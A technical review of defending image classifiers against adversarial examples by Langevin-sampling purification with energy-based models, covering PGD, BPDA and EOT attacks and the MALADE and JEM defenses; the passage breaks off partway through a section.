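# Purifying adversarial images by long Langevin sampling with energy-based models

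## Adversarial images, energy-based models and Langevin sampling

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Purification is a defense that transforms every incoming image before classification to try to remove the attacker's change. One purification method uses an energy-based model (EBM), a neural network that assigns each possible image a number called its energy, which is low for images that resemble natural ones and high for the rest. The method changes the incoming image in a thousand or more small steps, each of which moves it towards lower energy and adds some random noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

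For purification to work, the Langevin steps must erase the attack well before they erase what the picture shows, and an attacker who knows the whole procedure must be unable to find a change that survives it. Stating these conditions precisely takes some mathematics.

### What the attacker may do

A classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example $x'$ as an image that is close to $x$ under some distance measure and that the classifier gets wrong.

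A numerical limit defines how close an adversarial image must stay to the original. Researchers usually scale images so that each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and since an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, one level is 1/255. The usual limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight levels each. This is a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest single change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a typical limit for it on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 evenly moves each value by about 0.009, a little over two levels. Concentrating the same $\ell_2$ change in a small patch alters that patch much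 more. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ limit, so a robustness figure means little unless the limit is given with it.

The attacker in this literature is nearly always a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defense. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Athalye and his co-authors add that it makes no sense to cap the attacker's computing time, which matters for any slow defense. A defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

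Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within the stated limit. An image should count as robust only if no permitted change fools the classifier, but an image of 3,072 numbers has too many permitted changes to check them all. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so a suboptimal attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Failed attacks therefore cannot prove that a defense works, however many there are, although one successful attack can refute it.

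### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $L$ be the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the true label $y$, and let $S$ be the set of permitted images around the original. PGD starts at a random point in $S$ and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value increases the classifier's loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_S$ returns anything outside $S$ to the nearest permitted value. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and a limit of 8/255, a value can move from its original level to the limit in four steps. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign.

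In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how good PGD is by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers ordinary networks, whose gradients are informative, but not defenses that spoil the gradients.

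PGD is highly effective against naturally trained classifiers, which have seen only ordinary images in training. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), the paper that introduced the long-chain defense, reports that PGD within 8/255 reduced such a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to zero.

Mądry and colleagues proposed to build the attack into the training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

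where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ is here the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is PGD's job. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever PGD finds. This is adversarial training, and in 2017 it gave a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. That looks poor beside 95%, but it held up when others attacked it, and it became the standard against which people measure other defenses.

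Adversarial training requires retraining the network, with several attack steps for every weight update, and it tends to protect best against the kind of attack used in training. Athalye et al. noted in 2018 that adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave only limited robustness under other distance measures, and that the method was hard to run on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

### Why anyone would rather purify

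A purifier $T$ processes the image before an unchanged classifier $f$, which then computes $f(T(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. It could therefore protect a classifier that is already trained and deployed. Hill and colleagues argue that a single purifier might serve many classifiers and tasks, whereas adversarial training requires a new robust network for each. There is also no particular reason to expect a purifier trained on ordinary images, without reference to any attack, to work better against attacks in one norm than in another.

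A transformation strong enough to remove the attack tends to damage the image too. Heavy noise, for instance, masks the attack but also sharply reduces the accuracy of a naturally trained classifier. Many earlier defenses avoided this problem by training the classifier on transformed images, which gives up purification's main advantage of protecting a classifier without retraining it. Purification needs a strong transformation whose outputs still look natural, which is a reason to use a model of natural images.

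### Energy, and how a network learns it

An EBM turns energies into a probability density:

$$p(x;\theta) = \frac{e^{-U(x;\theta)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \int e^{-U(x;\theta)}\,dx.$$

Here $U$ is a network that takes an image and returns one number. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that the advantage of this form is that $U$ can be almost any network, because its outputs don't have to integrate to a fixed value. Dividing by the normalizing constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1. But $Z$ is an integral over all possible images, which have 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, and nobody can compute it.

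For comparing two images $Z$ does no harm, because it cancels. An image whose energy is lower by 5 has $e^5$, or about 148, times the density. For training it does not cancel. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the weights that make the training images as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizes the average negative log-density over the data distribution $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p(X;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[U(X;\theta)] + \log Z(\theta).$$

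The gradient of the first term is easy, since any deep-learning library can differentiate $U$ on a batch of training images. For the second, differentiate under the integral:

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\int \nabla_\theta e^{-U(x;\theta)}\,dx = -\int \frac{e^{-U(x;\theta)}}{Z}\,\nabla_\theta U(x;\theta)\,dx = -\mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta U(X;\theta)].$$

The fraction in the third expression is the model's own density, which is why the integral becomes an average over images drawn from the model. Putting the two together,

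$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla_\theta U(X^+;\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta U(X^-;\theta)],$$

with $X^+$ a real image and $X^-$ one drawn from the model. Training steps against this gradient, so each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the images that the model currently produces. When the two kinds have the same distribution, the terms cancel and learning stops.

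We can check this in one dimension with $U(x;\theta) = (x-\theta)^2/2$, which makes the model a bell curve centred on $\theta$. Here $\nabla_\theta U = \theta - x$, which averages to zero over the model's samples and to $\theta$ minus the data mean over the data. The gradient is therefore also $\theta$ minus the data mean, so training correctly moves $\theta$ to the data mean.

In that example the average over the model can be calculated by hand, but with a neural network there is no formula for it. The first term can be averaged over the training set, but the second requires drawing images from $p$, and drawing new ones after each update because the update changes $p$. This sampling takes most of the computation in training an EBM and causes most of the problems.

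### The Langevin update

The usual way to draw the samples is Langevin sampling, which repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_x U(x_k) + \tau z_k.$$

The gradient is now with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. The constant $Z$ does not affect it because $Z$ does not depend on $x$. The middle term moves the image toward lower energy. The last term adds noise, where $z_k$ contains a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for every colour value and $\tau$ sets the size of the noise.

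Shrinking the noise coefficient without changing the gradient coefficient would make the update sample from a different distribution. Halving the noise, for example, gives a density proportional to $e^{-4U}$, which is far more concentrated on the lowest energies. With no noise, the update is plain gradient descent and stops at the nearest minimum.

Hill and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$, so the noise in each step moves each colour value by about 2.5 levels out of 255. Because the noise is random, its total effect grows with the square root of the number of steps. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the noise alone would move a typical value by about 0.03 after 10 steps, which is about the size of the 8/255 attack limit, and by nearly 0.4 after 1,500 steps. That much noise would ruin any picture by itself, so if the result of a long run still looks like a photograph, the energy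 gradient has been pulling it back throughout.

The successive images form a Markov chain, since each image depends only on the one before it, and the number of updates $K$ is the chain length. The density $p$ is the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that an image drawn from $p$ still has distribution $p$ after an update, but this is exact only for infinitely small steps. Song and Kingma state that, under some regularity conditions, the image's distribution is guaranteed to converge to $p$ as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. They describe the error from a small finite step as typically negligible, and an extra accept-or-reject test at each step can remove it.

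The infinite number of steps is the harder condition to meet. Nobody can run each chain to the limit for every weight update, so training chains are short. One old shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts them at training images and stops after a fixed number of steps. Another continues earlier chains from a stored bank of past samples. Stopping chains early biases the gradient estimate. In *Stochastic Security*, the training chains have 100 steps, while the chains that purify an image at test time have 1,500, so the defense depends on how the model behaves far beyond the length of any single training chain. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, used the name convergent learning for training after which long chains still produce realistic images, and it turned out to be the exception.

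### Two wells

What a long chain remembers of its starting point is easiest to see in one dimension. Take the energy

$$U(x) = h\,(x^2-1)^2,$$

which has two wells, with their bottoms at $-1$ and $1$, and a barrier of height $h$ between them at $0$. The stationary distribution puts half its weight in each well and very little on the barrier, where for $h=5$ the density is 148 times lower than at the bottoms.

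Start a chain at $x = 1.2$, a little up the side of the right-hand well, with $h = 5$ and $\tau = 0.05$. Near the bottom the gradient removes about 5% of the average displacement at every step. After 60 steps less than a twentieth of the original 0.2 is left, and the position within the well is essentially random. Crossing to the other well is a different matter. It takes a run of lucky noise to climb the barrier, and Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the average waiting time as approximately

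$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(1)\,|U''(0)|}}\;e^{h},$$

where the second derivatives measure how sharply the energy curves at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. Here they are $8h$ and $-4h$, so the time is about $1.11\,e^h/h$. One Langevin step advances time by $\tau^2/2$, which makes the average wait roughly 26,000 steps. The formula is an approximation that gets better as the barrier gets higher. Double the barrier to $h=10$ and the wait is about two million steps.

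Mixing is the process by which a chain's state becomes independent of its starting point. This chain is metastable, meaning that it mixes within a well in dozens of steps but takes tens of thousands to mix between wells. At $h=5$, a chain of 1,500 steps has entirely lost the initial 0.2 but has only about a 5 or 6% chance of having changed wells.

Purification rests on the hope that images behave the same way, with the attack as the 0.2 and the class as the well. The chain must run long enough to remove the attack but stop before the class is lost. If it ran all the way to its stationary distribution, the output would have nothing to do with the input. The EBM is trained without labels, so its wells need not coincide with the classes of a classifier. Hill and colleagues state that their method requires this alignment and report finding it in experiments.

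### Attacking through a defense

A purifier also makes the attacker's gradient harder to compute. PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, and that image now passes through the sampling chain before it reaches the classifier. To compute the exact, end-to-end gradient, the attacker must differentiate through every sampling step. The derivative of one Langevin step is the matrix $I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)$, where $\nabla^2 U$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The derivative of a chain of $K$ steps is the product of $K$ such matrices.

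Products like that can shrink or grow exponentially. In the two-well example with $h=5$, a step near the bottom of a well contributes a factor of 0.95, and 1,500 of those multiply to less than $10^{-33}$. A step near the top of the barrier contributes 1.025, which grows to about 12 within a hundred steps. The vanishing gradient is accurate for tiny nudges, which make no difference to the outcome at the bottom of the well. But it doesn't show the attacker that a larger push in the right direction would carry the starting point over the barrier. PGD would stay where it started, and the evaluation would record the image as robust.

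Athalye and his co-authors named the general problem obfuscated gradients. A defense with this problem is designed in a way that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, so it looks robust to gradient attacks when it is not. They found three causes. The defense may contain operations that have no derivative or a misleading one (shattered gradients), it may be random, so that a single run gives a poor estimate of the gradient, or it may be a long iterated computation whose gradient vanishes or explodes. Langevin purification has the last two properties by construction. The paper examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no formal proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defenses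 they did not break.

They also listed five warning signs that a defense is hiding its gradients: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, random search finds adversarial images that PGD misses, a larger perturbation limit does not help the attack, or an attack with no limit still fails on some images. A defense can show none of these signs and still be hiding its gradients. The original paper warned that the list might not be complete, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that treating it as sufficient proof had become a trend.

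To get past shattered gradients, Athalye and his co-authors devised the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward, and on the way back substitutes the derivative of some simpler function that roughly resembles it. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the image it was given, so the simplest substitute is the identity:

$$\nabla_x f(T(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=T(\hat{x})}.$$

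The attack purifies the image, finds a change to the purified image that would worsen the classifier's prediction, and applies that change to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the real defense on the forward pass is essential. Attacks that used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes did far worse or failed altogether.

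BPDA also works when gradients exist but are useless. PixelDefend, an earlier purifier, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a naturally trained classifier. It dismissed end-to-end attacks, arguing that the gradients vanish and that the attacks require too much computation. BPDA does not need those gradients, and it reduced this accuracy to 9%.

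Randomness calls for the other technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), which comes from a different problem. An adversarial image on a screen often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted examples that survive such changes, so they optimized the average result over a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. Their best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same average works when the defender supplies the randomness, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

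$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim \mathcal{T}}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim \mathcal{T}}[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

The attacker runs the defense $H$ times at each step, with fresh random numbers every time, and follows the mean direction. One 2018 defense randomly resized and padded its inputs, and its paper called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

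An attacker facing a Langevin chain can combine the two methods by averaging the identity approximation over many runs, as Hill and colleagues did to test their own defense. The identity is a reasonable approximation when the purifier changes the image little, but this is less clear over 1,500 noisy steps, and Croce and colleagues warn that this form of BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations. Accuracy against this attack is therefore only an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy, and the bound may be loose.

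## The first Langevin defenses, 2018-2019

Defenders were already moving attacked images towards higher probability before anyone used Langevin sampling to do it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a PixelCNN, a generative model that expresses the probability of an image as a product with one factor per colour value, each depending on the values before it. The product has no unknown normalizing constant, so the probability of a given image can be computed directly. Trained only on ordinary images, the PixelCNN gave adversarial CIFAR-10 images systematically lower probability than the originals, even though the changes were barely visible. Song and colleagues took this as the reason that classifiers fail on such images, but random noise of the same size also made the images improbable and lowered their classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. Low probability can therefore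 help to detect an attack, but it doesn't explain why the attack works.

PixelDefend goes through the colour values in order and replaces each one with the most probable value within 16 levels of the input. It uses no randomness or gradients. Song and colleagues had also tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, but it made the image less probable from most starting points.

With an ordinary classifier behind it, PixelDefend was about 85% accurate on unmodified images. Its accuracy fell to 71%, 46% and 24% against attacks of up to 2, 8 and 16 levels, which used only the classifier's gradients. When Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system, the gradients vanished, and after ten hours of computing on 100 images the attack returned the originals. Athalye and colleagues cut the 46% to 9% with their BPDA attack. They tested it with PixelCNN++, a close relative of PixelDefend's original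 model, because a trained copy was available. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier, although Song and colleagues had claimed up to 70% accuracy for that combination.

### A gradient from a denoising autoencoder

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the greedy search with Langevin steps. They called their defense MALADE, after MALA, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. A Langevin step needs only the gradient of the log density, which for an EBM is $-\nabla_x U$, and they obtained this gradient without training an EBM.

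They used a denoising autoencoder, a network $r$ that receives an image with added noise and tries to return the clean one. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x+\nu)-x\|^2,$$

where $\nu$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $v$, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, $\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,v]$. Now let $p_\sigma$ be the density of the noisy images, which is the data density blurred by the noise. Differentiating its logarithm gives

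$$\nabla_v \log p_\sigma(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,v]-v}{\sigma^2} = \frac{r(v)-v}{\sigma^2}.$$

The autoencoder's output minus its input points towards higher density. Training the autoencoder requires no Markov chains, which are the most computationally intensive part of training an EBM. However, the gradient is that of the blurred density. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\sigma = 0.1$, or about 25 pixel levels, which is three times the usual attack limit.

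Each MALADE step adds a multiple of this gradient and some fresh noise to the image. In full MALA, a Metropolis correction follows, the accept-or-reject test that removes the error from finite steps. It treats the new image $x'$ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,g(x\,|\,x')}{p(x)\,g(x'\,|\,x)}\right\},$$

where $g(x'\,|\,x)$ is the probability density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If the test fails, the chain stays at $x$ for that step. But MALADE, despite its name, leaves the correction out. Srinivasan and colleagues say in a footnote that the uncorrected version behaves reasonably for moderate step sizes. The autoencoder would not directly supply the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ anyway, since it gives a direction and no density. The omission probably matters little for a defense that never runs its chain to the stationary distribution. Their example images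 show the chain after 1, 10 and 25 steps, which is short-run sampling.

### What the labels add

A chain that climbs towards high density may end up among images of the wrong class. In one of their examples an attack made a handwritten 6 look like an 8 to the classifier. The plain chain removed the 8 and turned the digit into a 5. Their remedy was to use the density of images within a class, $p(x\,|\,y)$. Since the defender does not know the class of the incoming image, MALADE averages over the classes, weighting each by its probability given the image:

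$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y|x)}\big[\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y)\big].$$

Written out, however, the average loses the labels again. By Bayes' rule,

$$\sum_y p(y\,|\,x)\,\frac{\nabla_x p(x\,|\,y)}{p(x\,|\,y)} = \frac{1}{p(x)}\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla_x p(x\,|\,y) = \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

which is the gradient that the plain chain already uses. If the class probabilities are exact, the supervised variant should make no difference.

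In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MALADE clearly beat the plain chain at every attack strength, probably because of how it was trained. Srinivasan and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's objective, the classifier's loss on the restored image, so the network learned to restore images in a way that leads this classifier to the right label. The small-noise theory behind the formula no longer holds closely with noise as heavy as theirs, so the extra term has an effect. It also ties the purifier to labels and to one classifier, which makes it less appealing than a purifier that could serve many.

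### MALADE's results and the 0.48%

Srinivasan and colleagues tested MALADE with an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The MNIST rows below give the worst result over several $\ell_\infty$ attacks, including BPDA with EOT. The other rows give the result of 100-step PGD. TinyImagenet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and limit | Ordinary | Ordinary + MALADE | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained + MALADE |
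|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 82.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.02% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.48% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| TinyImagenet, 1/255 | 9.5% | 10.1% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| TinyImagenet, 4/255 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 12.8% | 13.2% |

MALADE's MNIST figures depend heavily on the attack. They look particularly strong at 0.4, where the adversarially trained network faced a larger attack than it had trained on. At 0.4, white-box PGD left MALADE with 93.5%, but images made against a different network, without any access to MALADE, left it with 76.9%. A white-box attack doing worse than a transfer attack is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, and the paper itself attributes PGD's weakness on MNIST to them. BPDA with EOT lowered the figure to 62.2%, and a better attack might lower it further.

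On colour photographs, MALADE failed almost completely to defend an ordinary classifier. Srinivasan and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 0.48% on CIFAR-10 against PGD within 8/255, even though the attack was not adaptive. Hill and colleagues list the same figure in their comparison of defenses, citing the preprint under the title *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*. They leave out the 33.9% for the adversarially trained classifier, which is reasonable because almost all of that accuracy came from the adversarial training.

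### Classification by lowest energy

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained an actual EBM and also used it as the classifier. Their network computes an energy $E(x,y)$ for an image $x$ and a class $y$, and predicts the class with the lowest energy. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with chains of 60 Langevin steps. The chains started from random noise 5% of the time and otherwise from a persistent image bank, which stored 10,000 earlier samples.

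Picking the lowest energy is not quite the same as picking the most probable class. When the classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\,|\,x) \propto \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(y)},$$

with a separate normalizing constant for each class. Adding 5 to every energy of one class leaves that class's density unchanged, because $Z(y)$ absorbs it, but changes which class has the lowest energy. Maximum-likelihood training does nothing to keep these offsets equal. Du and Mordatch did add a weak penalty on large energies, which would hold them roughly in line. This may be part of the reason that the model's natural accuracy was only 49.6%.

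To defend an image, they ran 10 sampling steps from it under each class's energy, kept every colour value within 0.03 of the input, and then compared the final energies. This limit confines the chain to an $\ell_\infty$ ball with a radius of just under 8 colour levels. Their long chains produced oversaturated images, and Hill and colleagues see the ball as the way they avoided that problem.

Du and Mordatch attacked the model with 20 steps of PGD and reported that the model beat the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for $\ell_\infty$ limits above 13/255, though that network had trained only on attacks within 8/255. They also found that PGD worked worse when it took gradients through the sampling steps than when it ignored them. An attacker who accounts for the whole defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this again suggests that the gradients through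 the chain were of little use to the attacker.

### The re-test at 8/255

Hill and colleagues tested the model again, with PGD against the base classifier and a limit of 8/255:

| Purification | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 32.2% |
| 10 steps | 48.9% | 36.7% |
| 1,500 steps (1,000 images) | 48.7% | 37.5% |

The model has most of its robustness before any sampling. Du and Mordatch had used spectral normalization, which limits how fast the energy can change as the image changes, and this may be why a small attack changes the energies relatively little. Ten steps of sampling add 4.5 points, and another 1,490 steps add 0.8, which is less than the statistical error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 images.

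The attack in this re-test does not account for the sampling, so the last two rows favor the defense. Hill and colleagues did not run BPDA with EOT against the defense, partly because sampling from such a large network is slow. Even so, the model's accuracy on unmodified images is barely above the 46% that adversarial training had achieved under attack in 2017.

### Does the ball keep the attack in?

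Hill and colleagues argue that confining the chain to a ball preserves part of the attack however long the chain runs. If the attacker shifts a colour value by $\delta$, and the chain can move it by at most $\rho$ from there, the value stays at least $|\delta|-\rho$ away from the original. For an attack of 8/255 and a radius of 0.03, this is only 0.0014, or about a third of a level, but at 16/255 more than 8 of the 16 levels must remain. So at the large limits where Du and Mordatch claimed their advantage, the sampling could not have undone the attack, and the robustness must have come largely from the energy function.

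The argument needs more than this to work at 8/255. The original image is very nearly within reach, but only at the far edge of the ball, and the chain has to have a reason to stay there. Take a single colour value with the original at 0 and energy $x^2/2s^2$. A free chain eventually averages 0, wherever it started. A chain confined to within 0.03 of the attacked value, 0.0314, does not:

- With $s=0.1$, the energy is nearly flat across the ball, and the long-run average keeps about 97% of the attack.
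- With $s=0.01$, the energy rises steeply enough to hold the chain near the edge, and the average keeps about 28%.

In both cases, the chain's position in the ball eventually stops depending on where it started, but the ball stays centred on the attacked image however many steps the chain runs. Du and Mordatch used noise of 0.005 per step in training. At that level, noise alone would move a typical pixel value to the edge of the ball in about 36 steps, so most of a 1,500-step run would add nothing.

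The re-test fits this account, assuming the 1,500-step run kept the ball, as its steady natural accuracy suggests. In the same re-test, a joint energy-based classifier without the ball gained 11 points of accuracy under attack between 10 and 1,500 steps but lost 15 points of natural accuracy. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models differ in much more than the ball.

PixelDefend shows that a wide ball is not enough either. Its radius of 16 levels leaves ample room to undo an attack of 2 levels, yet such attacks still lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 71%. Hill and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would run the Du and Mordatch model for 1,500 steps with and without the ball. Removing the ball would let the images oversaturate, so accuracy might well fall even if the sampling removed the attack.

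## Joint energy-based classifiers and their robustness claim, 2019-2020

Du and Mordatch's energy model labelled only about half of its test images correctly. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to derive an energy from a network that classifies well. They called the result a joint energy-based model (JEM). With ten sampling steps, its reported accuracy under attacks of 8/255 matched that of standard adversarial training. A few months later Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked JEM again and reduced that accuracy from about 48% to 10%.

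### An energy from the logits

A classifier turns its logits $f(x)[y]$ into class probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)[y']}}.$$

Grathwohl and colleagues use the same logits to define a joint density of images and labels,

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z},$$

with a single constant $Z$ for all images and classes. Summing over the classes gives the density of the image alone:

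$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z} = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad U(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}.$$

The energy of an image is therefore the negative log-sum-exp of its logits. When one logit is far above the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that logit. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax, so the network classifies exactly as before.

Suppose an image has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The class probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the energy is $-\log 11.11 = -2.41$. Adding 3 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by about 20, so the probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls to $-5.41$ and the density of the image rises by the same factor.

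Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so ordinary classifier training does not constrain this shift, and JEM can use it to model the images. Shifting the logit of a single class does change the softmax, and training on labels corrects it. Du and Mordatch's model had no such correction for the offsets between its classes.

### Training and sampling

The joint density splits into two factors, $\log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y\,|\,x)$. Grathwohl and colleagues train the second factor with the usual classification loss and the first with the EBM gradient. With $\hat{x}$ for a sampled image, the loss to minimize is

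$$-\log p(y\,|\,x) + U(x) - U(\hat{x}) = -f(x)[y] + \log\sum_{y'} e^{f(\hat{x})[y']}.$$

The log-sum-exp of the real image's logits appears in both terms that contain $x$ and cancels. Each update therefore raises the correct logit of a real image and lowers the logits of a sampled image.

Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split because the classification loss is exact, whereas short chains bias the estimate for $p(x)$. The bias still affects the classifier, since both parts train the same weights, but accuracy was much higher with the split. On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9%, while the same network trained on $p(x\,|\,y)$, as Du and Mordatch had done, reached 30.1%. An ordinary version of the network reached 95.8%, or 93.6% without batch normalization, a standard layer that JEM also leaves out, so the energy training lowered accuracy by less than one point.

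The sampled images come from chains of 20 steps. A chain continues from a persistent image bank of 10,000 earlier states 95% of the time, and otherwise starts from uniform noise. Each step is

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \hat{x}_k - \nabla U(\hat{x}_k) + 0.01\,z_k,$$

on a scale where colour values run from $-1$ to 1.

In practice, JEM's sampler is close to gradient descent with a little noise, rather than proper Langevin sampling. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, a proper Langevin update would multiply the gradient by $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$. JEM multiplies it by 1, which is 20,000 times as much. Matching the noise to the gradient instead would require a standard deviation of 1.41, which would wipe out the image in one step. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler is no longer strictly valid, and they say that most large-scale EBM work at the time made the same compromise.

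### How training diverged

Grathwohl and colleagues write that the models they used for their results regularly diverged during training. Because an EBM's likelihood cannot be computed, it can be hard to tell whether the model is learning, so they had to judge by inspecting samples and energies. When training goes well, the energies of real and sampled images stay in the same range. Occasionally, however, the sample bank returned a sample with much higher energy than the rest, higher even than random noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others in the batch, and the model diverged.

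The researchers training the joint energy-based classifier tried limiting the size of the gradients, limiting the energies and ignoring samples with unusual energies. None of these stabilized training without making the model a worse classifier or generator. A lower learning rate and more sampling steps per update worked consistently, but both slowed learning. The researchers usually went back to a saved copy of the model and continued with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

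Each sampling step takes about as much compute as one training step of an ordinary classifier, so with chains of 20 steps, every update takes roughly twenty times as much. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that the method "adds little overhead". Without a bank, when each chain started afresh, stable training required at least 80 steps, and even those models eventually diverged. The bank made training four times faster but less stable. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, still list unstable training and weak adversarial robustness among JEM's problems.

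On CIFAR-10, young chains in the bank almost always looked like frogs, and old ones almost always looked like cars. Grathwohl and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in training with a persistent bank. They also found that cars had the highest density of any class, and that the 100 most probable samples were all cars. A sampler that turned frogs into cars over long chains would be a bad purifier, even if it removed the attack. But these chains started from noise and ran while the weights were changing, so they don't show what the finished model would do to a photograph of a frog.

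### Zero, one or ten steps

Grathwohl and colleagues defended an image by running a few sampling steps from it and classifying the result. They tested 0, 1 and 10 steps and named the variants JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10. Unlike Du and Mordatch, they did not confine the chain to a ball around the input.

They also had reason to expect some robustness from JEM-0, although it does no sampling. Like adversarial training, EBM training uses gradients to produce images that increase some output of the network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the effect.

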